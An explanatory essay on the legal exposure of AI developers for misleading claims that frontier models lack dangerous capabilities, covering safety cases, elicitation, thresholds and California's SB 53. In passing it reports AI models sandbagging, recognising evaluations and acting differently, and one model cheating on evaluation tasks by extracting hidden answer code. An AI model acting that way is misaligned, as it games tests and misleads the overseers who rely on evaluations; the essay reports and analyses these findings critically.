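# Legal exposure for misleading statements about what frontier AI models can do

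## What developers say their models cannot do

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, train these models and sell access to them. The skills that make a model useful to a programmer or a biologist could also help someone break into a water utility or make a pathogen. So before releasing a model, developers run dangerous-capability tests, in which they give it tasks that stand in for parts of a harmful project and record how far it gets. If they then release the model, they often justify the decision partly with an inability claim, which is a statement that the model lacks some dangerous capability or has not reached a stated level of it.

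Developers may have poor grounds for some of their claims that a model cannot do something. Whether a developer faces legal consequences for such a claim depends on who relied on it, which law covers that person, and how much a claimant or regulator must prove about a model that the developer knows far better than anyone else.

Most inability claims appear in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its testing, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two sets of safeguards) runs to more than 200 pages, and Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. A system card draws on the developer's safety framework, its published rules for assessing and managing severe risks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes such a framework as a company-wide policy covering every frontier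 system the developer builds. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous capability at which the developer's own rules, or the law, require more safeguards. OpenAI's framework is the Preparedness Framework, with levels named High and Critical, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Inability as a safety argument

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) applied to AI a practice from older industries. A safety case is a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. They described four types of argument a developer can make: that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe (inability), that outside restraints stop it (control), that it would behave well even though it could do harm (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers vouch for it (deference). They expected developers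 to rely on these roughly in that order as systems improved.

An inability argument, in their account, needs all of the following to hold:

- Testers have identified ways in which users, or the system itself, could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained the system.
- They have designed proxy tasks, such that a system that fails the tasks could not carry out those strategies.
- The system fails the tasks even after developers fine-tune it (train it further) to succeed at them.
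- Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability is there.
- The system will stay incapable throughout its time in use, even as it learns or people modify it.
- The testers are good enough, compared with real users, at finding dangerous strategies.

Clymer and colleagues doubted the last premise most openly. Users can add "scaffolding" to a model, software that lets it use tools and work through a problem in steps, and testers will probably not find the best scaffolding for any particular task. A developer therefore has to argue that future gains from scaffolding will be small, or promise to watch for them and reassess.

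Later that year, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) worked out the argument for hacking. Its top-level claim is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It divides attacks into conventional ones, which developers can test for, and novel ones, for which it offers only monitoring after release. For conventional attacks, it lists combinations of attacker, method and target, starting with the easiest, because a model that cannot help with an easy attack is unlikely to help with a hard one. The worked example concerns a person with some technical background but no security expertise who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

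That claim is still too vague to test, so they substitute capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set covers finding vulnerabilities and another covers exploiting them, with pass marks based on how people at each skill level perform. The claim then becomes that the model scored below the apprentice's mark, which can be measured. The argument also requires that the low score reflect low ability. Testers may instead have put too little into the prompts, tools, training and computing budget that bring out the most a model can do, a problem known as weak elicitation. Or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

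At this point, a claim about national cyber risk rests on a test score, and each inference connecting the two can fail. Goemans and colleagues list ways this could happen, which they call "defeaters". Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the model does badly on. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so testers may not know to look for them. A hostile state may have better training data than the evaluator. Their main remedy for that last problem is a conservative threshold that leaves a margin between the score and real danger. They leave a few of the inferences as assumptions and present the overall argument as a proof of concept.

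The UK government's AI Security Institute points out in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is already making an inability argument, whether or not they spell it out. It cautions that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the threshold.

### Where practice stands in 2026

Developers have since made part of the shift that Clymer and colleagues predicted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treated all three models in the family as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, so the company relied on safeguards for those dangers. It still claimed that none of the models reached Critical, the next level up, in cybersecurity, or High in AI self-improvement. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next frontier model.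 By November it had placed both Astra and Sol at Critical for cybersecurity and Astra at High for self-improvement, according to a company passage that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The only inability claim left in that passage is that Sol does not reach High for self-improvement.

Anthropic's claims about weapons have weakened in a similar way. The company's CB-1 level covers models that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In September it reached the same judgment about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes a broader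 argument about misaligned models. One of its eight claims is that the models have limited "covert capabilities", and others concern the models' alignment and mitigation.

Sandbagging has also become a more realistic possibility. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instances. But according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the successor model's outputs expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than those of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

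Developers still make inability claims, but now about higher levels of capability and often with a narrow margin. The AI Security Institute advised having less confidence in such claims under those conditions.

### Five kinds of statement

Developers phrase their claims in several ways, and the differences matter a good deal once a lawyer gets involved.

**"The model cannot do X"** is a sweeping claim about the world, since a single success by anyone would refute it. Developers seldom make it without qualification. OpenAI wrote of GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra that "in cybersecurity testing they were unable to carry out" autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. The words "in cybersecurity testing" make this closer to a test report, though a hurried reader may well miss them.

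**"It is below our threshold."** This claim compares the model with a line the developer drew itself, usually in words. OpenAI considers a model Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Reasonable testers could disagree about how many systems count as "many" and how new a strategy must be to count as "novel". Developers can also change their thresholds, as Anthropic did for AI research and novel weapons in its August report. A model below the threshold may still be dangerous. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but said in the same passage that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced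 attackers.

Developers base some threshold claims on comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 opens its risk assessment by stating that the model is "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 similarly states that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and kept several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2. Relying on an earlier assessment is a sensible way to save work, but it carries any mistake in that assessment into the next one.

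Some statements report only how a model scored on a particular test. Anthropic reports, for example, that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 software vulnerabilities that others had already published, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Someone with the same model, test and settings could check these scores. In reporting them, the developer makes no claim about how the model would do on a different test.

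**"We cannot rule X out"** is a statement about evidence and, strictly speaking, does not claim that the model cannot do X. It is the most cautious of the five statements, but it could still mislead if the developer already had proof that the model can do X.

The statement **"We followed our framework"** describes the developer's own conduct. Buhl and colleagues point out that following a framework does not establish that a system is safe, because someone must also show that the framework's thresholds are in the right place. The framework may also not commit the developer to much. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the current version of Anthropic's policy as a plan the company can change at any time.

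### Four audiences

Different laws protect different readers of a system card. California's SB 53 protects the public by restricting what developers may say about catastrophic risk. The EU AI Act protects regulators by imposing fines for giving the European Commission misleading information. Customers can turn to consumer-protection law on deception, and investors to securities law. Developers already write with some of these laws in mind. Anthropic, for example, maintains a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to show how it meets SB 53 and the EU's code of practice.

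A developer can give different audiences different answers. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic judged in the Mythos 5.2 system card that its use of the model did not double the pace of its progress. Mowshowitz thinks the evidence could not support that judgment. He gives the central estimate as 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. One day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the filing a company makes with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, and told investors that it had met the threshold. The two statements are technically compatible, because the policy applies where Anthropic will "observe or expect" the speed-up, and the filing relied on what it expects from future models. Still, someone who read only the system card would have had a rather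 different picture from someone who read the filing.

### Some legal vocabulary

An element of a crime or civil wrong is a fact that someone must prove to win a case. A deception claim might require proof that the company made a statement, that the statement was likely to mislead, and that it was material, meaning important enough to affect the decision of the person the law protects.

The burden of proof determines who must prove the elements of a case and how convincingly. In an American civil case, the party that sues must usually show that each element is more likely true than not. A criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

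Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same position, and it doesn't require bad intent. Scienter means intent to deceive or, in most US courts, recklessness about the truth. A developer that tested carelessly but believed its results may have been negligent. To show scienter, a claimant would normally need evidence of what people inside the company knew or chose to ignore.

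A civil penalty is money that a court or agency orders a wrongdoer to pay, usually to the state. It punishes without a criminal conviction, and it differs from damages, which compensate the people harmed.

### One invented claim, three sets of facts

The following example is hypothetical. A developer releases a model, M. Its safety framework puts the cyber threshold at 50% on a particular set of hacking tasks. In the system card the developer states that M is below the threshold, and reports a score of 38%. (Real thresholds are seldom this tidy, as OpenAI's definition of Critical shows. A number keeps the example simple.)

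- **Case A.** The testing was thin. The developer made little effort at elicitation, but it reported everything it knew.
- **Case B.** The developer also ran the test internally with better tools, and M scored 57%. The developer left that run out of the system card.
- **Case C.** The testing was thorough for its time and the developer reported all of it. Four months later, outsiders with new tools got M to 61%.

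The inability argument depends on the premise that the developer's testing brought out M's full ability. The developer in Case A did not do the work needed to support that premise. The developer in Case C did that work, but outsiders then found a method that its testers had not found. The developer in Case B had a result above its own threshold before it published.

In all three cases, the 38% figure accurately reports a real test. Any legal fault must therefore lie in the words "below the threshold", in the work done to support them, or in what the developer left out.

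## When an inability claim is false, misleading or merely unsupported

A developer accused of making an unjustified inability claim has a tempting general defence: nobody could ever prove such a claim false. Spelled out, the defence goes like this:

- One success proves that a model has a capability, but no number of failures proves that it lacks one.
- Scores depend on elicitation, so a tester with other tools or a bigger budget would have got a different number.
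- Tests are proxies. A model that fails a hacking exercise might still manage a real attack, and one that passes might not.
- Developers word their thresholds so loosely that reasonable people could put the same model on either side.
- A court therefore has no fact to compare the claim with, and can't find it false.

Much of the science in the defence is right, but the legal argument is weaker because it rests on the assumption that a claimant has to prove what the model can do.

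### Successes and failures

Researchers widely accept that a model's failure in a test proves less than a success. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the worst behaviour that testers find is typically only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports experiments that let models reason at greater length and resubmit answers. It describes the scores as a "conservative lower bound" because more elaborate methods might raise them.

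But this asymmetry mostly hurts the developer, who is claiming that a model can't do something. If anything, it gives developers a reason to word these claims carefully.

Civil courts do not require certainty, so a claimant can rely on imperfect tests, expert witnesses and inference, as in disputes over whether a product had a hidden defect.

The claimant still needs an example of success from the same model and version that the developer described. The success also can't depend on an expert or outside tool doing the hard part, because the developer will then say that the capability came from the expert or tool rather than the model.

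### How much the score depends on the tester

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games whose rules a player has to work out by playing. The games are harmless, but they give an unusually clean measurement of how much the testing set-up matters. In September 2026 the organisation behind the benchmark ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through it with two harnesses. (A harness is the software that passes each game to the model and sends back its moves.)

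ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The best score was 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. With reasoning effort set to "none", the model still scored 96.7% using the adapter.

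OpenAI had seen the same effect in July with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the company turned on retained reasoning and condensing, which it already used in its own products. OpenAI investigated because the low score puzzled it. A developer has much less reason to investigate a low score on a test for a dangerous capability, since that is the result it hoped for.

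Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, collected examples from safety testing in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR, an independent organisation that tests frontier models, had got 0.51 with the same model. Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to give the model several attempts. Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked these cases because outsiders can't see enough to do a systematic analysis. *Frontier Lag*, a 2026 audit of academic papers that test AI, cites METR's broader finding that, on some tasks, changes in elicitation moved scores much more than changes of model version did.

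Scoring rules can matter as much as tools. METR (2026) tried in June to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, meaning the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with that set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR could treat those attempts in three ways:

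| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that the error can go either way, since a model might behave well because testers are watching or badly because it detects that nothing in a simulation has consequences. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced awareness of being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts from one evaluation. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers current tests of covert capabilities weak, partly because models may recognise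 the tests and partly because they could deliberately underperform.

It is still unclear how much a model's awareness of being tested matters. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises work on both sides. In one study, researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. Another found that reasoning models' mentions of being in a test have little effect on what they do. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to know it was being tested.

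Test scores can be checked even though, as the defence rightly says, they depend heavily on elicitation. ARC Prize published both of its numbers, labelled the conditions and explained what each harness measures. METR published three estimates and told readers not to rely on any of them. These are ordinary factual reports of test scores. The problem arises when a developer omits the conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as "really just a claim about a testing configuration", but a reader who sees "below the threshold" in a system card will probably take it as a claim about the model.

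OpenAI's experience also suggests a minimum standard, which is to test a model for danger with settings at least as strong as those paying customers get. A company that uses weaker settings will have trouble explaining why the result is good evidence of what the product can do. Its position would be worse if it had used the stronger settings for the benchmark scores in its advertising.

### Proxies and loose thresholds

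A proxy can hide a real change in ability. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti found an example in OpenAI's report on its o3 model, which used a virology test in a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59% on that version, which suggests no progress. The test's makers later ran the harder format they recommend, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Scores on the easier version had probably reached their ceiling. The makers had not yet published their recommendation when OpenAI's report came out.

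In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) raise a deeper objection from safety engineering, which is that safety arguments for AI present a system as safe because its developer couldn't find problems with it at release. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. An inability claim usually has much less support, so if the proxy turns out to be poor, there may be little other evidence for the claim.

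This point is awkward for a developer to raise in its own defence, because the developer chose the proxy and told readers that a low score was evidence about how dangerous the model was. A claimant can challenge that connection without showing that the model is dangerous.

Loose thresholds protect developers better than precise ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine AI companies, found that thresholds in safety frameworks are "rarely quantitative". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's general definitions of its two capability levels. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", while Critical ones present a meaningful risk of "a qualitatively new threat vector". These definitions are as open to argument as OpenAI's cybersecurity definition of Critical. Only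 OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group approved the threat models behind them. A later dispute over the company's GPT-5.3-Codex model involved how to read OpenAI's wording.

Loose wording isn't necessarily evasive. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold for their own template because they thought a number would suggest a precision that nobody yet has. An evaluator may also be able to judge whether a model reaches a threshold when one measurement fails. METR got no usable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol but concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement.

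A claimant who tries to prove that a model had crossed a vaguely worded line will often fail, unless the model was far past it. But the developer needed a working test to decide that the model was below the line. If its staff treated 50% as the cut-off and the model scored 57%, vague language in the public framework won't help the developer much. If they had no working test, a claimant can fairly ask what the published claim was based on.

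### What reviewers have found in published reports

Several groups have checked whether developers' reports support their conclusions. Stein-Perlman reviewed the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had published by mid-2025, and complained mainly that the companies didn't explain how they got from results to conclusions.

OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3. One was close to saturation, and on the other three the model matched or beat human experts. OpenAI still placed its models just short of its High threshold, and Stein-Perlman could find no explanation of why, or of what result would have led it to a different conclusion. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic listed thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what those thresholds meant. Stein-Perlman was less critical of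 DeepMind's hacking results, which he thought were low enough to suggest that the company was right, although it hadn't stated its threshold.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked model reports more systematically in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, using STREAM, a reporting standard with 28 criteria. The criteria cover details such as the number of questions, the exact model version, the elicitation methods and the human scores. A group including McCaslin drew up the standard because, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), reports often gave outsiders too little information to vouch for their quality.

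Two analysts reviewed the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of their time. They assessed most of the tests independently, settled their differences with a third author, and sent the results to the companies for comment. At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and none met the other seven. No report included full details of elicitation or a concrete statement of what would falsify the developer's conclusion.

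Developers could make their claims easier to refute by saying in advance what result would refute them. A company that has declined to do this is in a weak position to argue in its defence that its claim can't be tested.

As of 2026, the Future of Life Institute credits the leading developers with structured elicitation, including tests on versions of a model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. But it found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. No company had tested the flagship models in the institute's index with human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a harmful task.

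*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) considers the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as cooperative as disclosure currently gets. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies evaluated the model, but key sections remained redacted and outsiders couldn't reproduce the safety-relevant claims. Outside testing can also be opaque. Most evaluation reports examined in *Audit Cards* (2025) left out the auditors' conflicts of interest and how much access they had.

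None of these reviews shows that a particular inability claim was false. The reviewers worked mainly from public documents, and a developer might have had good reasons that it didn't publish. The Future of Life Institute says that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Developers later shifted to relying on safeguards, a change that Stein-Perlman traces for biology in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. That shift doesn't show that the earlier claims were wrong either, since newer models can be more capable. The reviews do show that published reports often don't give enough evidence for their conclusions, and that an outsider usually can't tell whether the developer had further support that it didn't publish.

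### What a claimant can prove instead

A claimant can challenge an inability claim in three ways without measuring the model's true limits. Each relies on records of the developer's evidence and conduct.

The developer may have misreported its evidence. For example, it might have reported a score of 38% in the system card when the test log shows 57%, claimed that testers used the best available tools when they used none, or presented results from an earlier version as results for the released model. To prove this, the claimant needs the log, the test settings and someone who can interpret them.

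Accurate numbers can also mislead when a company puts them side by side. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread through the press after Astra's launch. Both scores were real, but they came from different harnesses, a fact the technology news site admits its own coverage left out. A developer could similarly play down a model's abilities by reporting only the score from the harness that gives the lower number.

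The second possibility is that the developer withheld contrary evidence. The claimant must show that a result existed before publication, that the right people knew about it (where the law requires knowledge), and that it would have changed what a reader took from the claim. Stein-Perlman noticed a mild public example. In discussing Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had said that it no longer considered one biology test valid for ruling out danger. Its Claude 4 report stated that the models were below the threshold without mentioning this earlier view. Readers could find the earlier document, but an unpublished test run is much harder to discover.

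Developers can credibly answer some of these complaints, because not every high score should be published. METR's 270-hour figure, for example, counts cheating as success, and leaving out such a number might spare readers some confusion. A court would want to know whether the company had a rule for excluding runs, whether it adopted that rule before seeing the results, and whether it also applied it to surprisingly low scores.

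Confidentiality agreements can also keep outside results from the public. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions because of the review, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

Finally, the developer may have lacked an adequate basis for the claim. It might have reported its tests accurately and hidden nothing, but tested too little to support what it said. American consumer-protection law requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim when it makes it. In other areas of law, a developer may reply that "below the threshold" was only an opinion, and securities law has special rules for opinions.

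Deciding how much testing is enough is hard. No regulator or court has settled this for dangerous capabilities, so the parties would probably rely on expert witnesses, the developer's own framework and its competitors' practices. STREAM could help show what competent reporting looks like, but competent reporting is different from competent testing. No company fully meets the STREAM standard either, so falling short of it is weak evidence that any one company was careless.

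Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for research papers. If authors can't show the evidence for a claim even to confidential reviewers, they may mention the claim as context but shouldn't use it to support a conclusion like "below threshold". This proposal is for an academic conference and has no legal force, but it reflects the sensible idea that a developer with weak evidence can always make a weaker claim.

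### What a later success shows

In Case C, outsiders got M to 61% four months after the developer had reported 38%. Whether this proves the developer wrong depends on what "below the threshold" meant.

On a narrow reading, the developer said that M scored under 50% with the best methods the developer had at the time. That was true in May and is still true in September. On a broad reading, the developer said that no method would get M to 50%. If M hasn't changed, the outsiders' result suggests that the broad claim was false from the start, although nobody knew it then. This isn't certain, because the new tools may have supplied some of the skill M lacked. ARC Prize raises this problem about tests in which Astra could write and run its own code, and treats those scores as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

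A false statement can also be reasonable. Except under a rule that punishes every false statement regardless of fault, a court would ask what the developer knew, or should have known, when it published. It therefore matters how outsiders get a higher score, as with the two settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. If outsiders reach 61% by turning on a feature that the developer already ships in its products, they have good evidence that its testing was careless, and Case C starts to look like Case A. If they needed a technique invented over the summer, the later result is very little evidence about the quality of the developer's work in the spring.

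The later result changes what the developer can say next. Each time the developer repeats "below the threshold" after learning of the 61%, it makes a new statement despite holding contrary evidence.

### The three cases compared

| Question | Case A: thin testing | Case B: 57% run left out | Case C: 61% four months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer misreport the test? | No | The 38% is accurate, but misleading on its own | No |
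| Did it withhold a contrary result? | No | Yes | No, there was none |
| Did it have an adequate basis? | Doubtful | Not if the 57% run was sound | Apparently |
| Was M below 50%? | Nobody knows | Not with the better tools | Not with the later tools |

The defence that nobody can prove these claims false is weakest in Case B, because the threshold is a number and the developer's own records contain a result above it. The developer could still argue that its framework meant the test with standard tools, or that the 57% run was faulty. A court can decide both questions from documents.

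Case A is less clear. The developer disclosed everything it knew, so an expert who read the whole system card could have seen how limited the testing was and discounted the conclusion, but a customer or investor who read only the words "below the threshold" could not. Whether the overconfident headline counts as misleading despite the full disclosure will depend on which reader the law protects.

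All three cases can look the same to the public for months. People see a 38% score and a reassuring sentence, and perhaps later a higher score from someone else. To tell the cases apart, a claimant has to find out what the developer had done and what it knew when it published.

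## California's SB 53 and the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk

Senate Bill 53, which California enacted in September 2025, forbids developers of frontier models from misleading people about catastrophic risk. A statement can violate the law even if nobody bought the model or lost money because of it. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. To win a case over a claim that a model cannot do something, the Attorney General would first have to show that the claim counts as a statement about catastrophic risk.

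The ban is in section 22757.12(e) of the state's Business and Professions Code. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online database of AI laws, reproduces the act. The ban has two parts and an exception:

- No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, or about how it manages that risk.
- No large frontier developer may make such a statement about how it implements its safety framework, or about whether it complies with it.
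- Neither rule applies to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances.

### Speakers and statements

A frontier developer is a company (or any other person) that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large developers must publish a safety framework, and the ban on misstating compliance with one applies only to them.

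The ban applies to the developer's own statements. It doesn't cover METR's conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of Critical for self-improvement, because METR isn't a frontier developer. If OpenAI repeated that conclusion in a system card, it would presumably be making the statement itself.

The legislature didn't define "statement" or restrict it to official documents. A system card counts, and the plain wording also covers a blog post, an interview with the chief executive or a confidential report to the state. In a LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one participant objected that this breadth gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The objection has some force for interviews and blog posts, where a company can stay silent, but less for system cards, because SB 53 also requires large developers to publish the results of their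 risk assessments.

### Whether "below our threshold" is about catastrophic risk

The statutory definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of these things:

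- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statement "M is below our cyber threshold" does not mention a billion-dollar disaster, so the developer could say that it had described only M's performance on some hacking tasks.

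The best reply draws on an earlier part of the same section, which requires a large developer to describe in its framework the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". If the cyber threshold is one of those, then by saying "below the threshold" the developer tells readers that M lacks such capabilities by its own measure. The developer must also publish the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments, which it can do in the system card. Having published the 38% for that purpose, it would struggle to persuade a court that the number was unrelated to catastrophic risk.

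A developer might also argue that if M poses no foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe, there was no catastrophic risk for the developer to make a statement about. On that reading, a developer could break the law by admitting to a risk and understating it, but would often escape liability by wrongly denying that any risk existed. A court would probably reject this argument, especially since the legislature told courts to construe the act liberally.

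The condition about human oversight is a bigger problem for the Attorney General. A model that helps a criminal plan a cyberattack seems to fall outside the definition if the criminal stays in charge, however good the help is. A threshold like the apprentice-level one that Goemans and colleagues used may therefore not concern catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity fits better because it covers models that work without human help. For M, the answer depends on whether the hacking tasks test the model working alone. Weapons claims don't have this problem, since expert-level help to a human is enough.

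The ban is harder to apply to claims about a model's ability to speed up its developer's AI research. Developers set thresholds for this ability, but it isn't on SB 53's list of catastrophic risks. The Attorney General would have to connect it to a listed risk, most plausibly a model's ability to evade control.

A claim that isn't about catastrophic risk itself may still be about the developer's "management of catastrophic risk". Comparing a model with a threshold to decide what safeguards it needs is management in the ordinary sense. The developer could argue that assessing is different from managing, because the act defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. That argument is rather weak if the developer used the comparison to justify a release.

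The rule against false statements about frameworks could also apply. It clearly covers "We followed our framework", and it may also cover "below our threshold", because that statement reports the result of applying the framework. The Attorney General would need to check which document the threshold comes from, because a false statement about a separate policy isn't automatically a false statement about the framework. Anthropic, for example, keeps its Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

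These provisions do not restrict where a developer sets its thresholds. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that raised its cyber threshold from 50% to 65% and explained why could then truthfully say that a model scoring 57% was below the threshold.

### False, misleading and material

The Attorney General can win by showing that a statement was misleading, even if it wasn't false. That helps a good deal in Case B, where the 38% score is accurate but readers will probably assume it was the highest the developer knew about.

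The legislature did not define "materially." Elsewhere the word usually refers to a decision by a buyer or an investor, and SB 53 involves neither. The legislature wrote in its opening findings that the government and the public need "timely and accurate information" from developers. A court might therefore ask whether the error would have mattered to an official or member of the public judging how dangerous the model was. A mistake about the number of test questions might not pass that test, but an error about which side of a threshold a model falls on should pass easily, since the developer's own framework attaches consequences to that threshold.

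The ban covers statements and doesn't mention omissions. A developer that makes no claim about biology hasn't made a misleading claim about it, although it may have failed in its separate duty to publish. An omission can still violate the ban if it makes something else in the document misleading.

The two prohibitions do not require the Attorney General to prove that the developer knew its statement was misleading. The developer's state of mind matters only under the exception.

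### Good faith and reasonableness

The exception protects a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances", so the developer must have honestly believed the statement and had good enough grounds for it. The exception may therefore not protect a developer that sincerely trusts a careless test, or one that finds a defensible wording for something it privately doubts.

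Together, the ban and the exception come close to a negligence standard with an added honesty requirement. The Attorney General doesn't have to prove scienter. The act also has no special rule for opinions, so a developer that presents "below the threshold" as its considered judgement must still have reached that judgement reasonably.

The legislature set no standard for elicitation, so it is unclear how much testing a developer must do before it can reasonably claim that a model lacks a capability. A court could look at what the developer's framework promised, what its competitors did and what tools its own customers were using. The statute's wording is in the past tense, which suggests that the court should judge a statement by what the developer could have known at the time.

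It is also unclear who has the burden of proof on good faith and reasonableness. Courts often expect the party that benefits from an exception to prove that it applies, and the legislature put this exception in its own paragraph. On that view, the developer would have to prove both. But *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the paragraph as clarifying what a materially false or misleading statement is. If good faith and reasonableness are part of that definition, the Attorney General would have to prove that one of them was missing.

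Legislators did assign the burden of proof in the act's whistleblower provisions. If a whistleblower sues over retaliation and shows that reporting contributed to it, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway. Legislators included no similar rule for false statements, and that omission could decide a case like A, where the evidence on reasonableness may be evenly balanced.

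### What large developers must publish

SB 53 also limits how much a large developer can keep to itself. Whenever it deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified one, it has to publish summaries of the following:

- the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework
- the results
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- what else it did to meet the framework's requirements.

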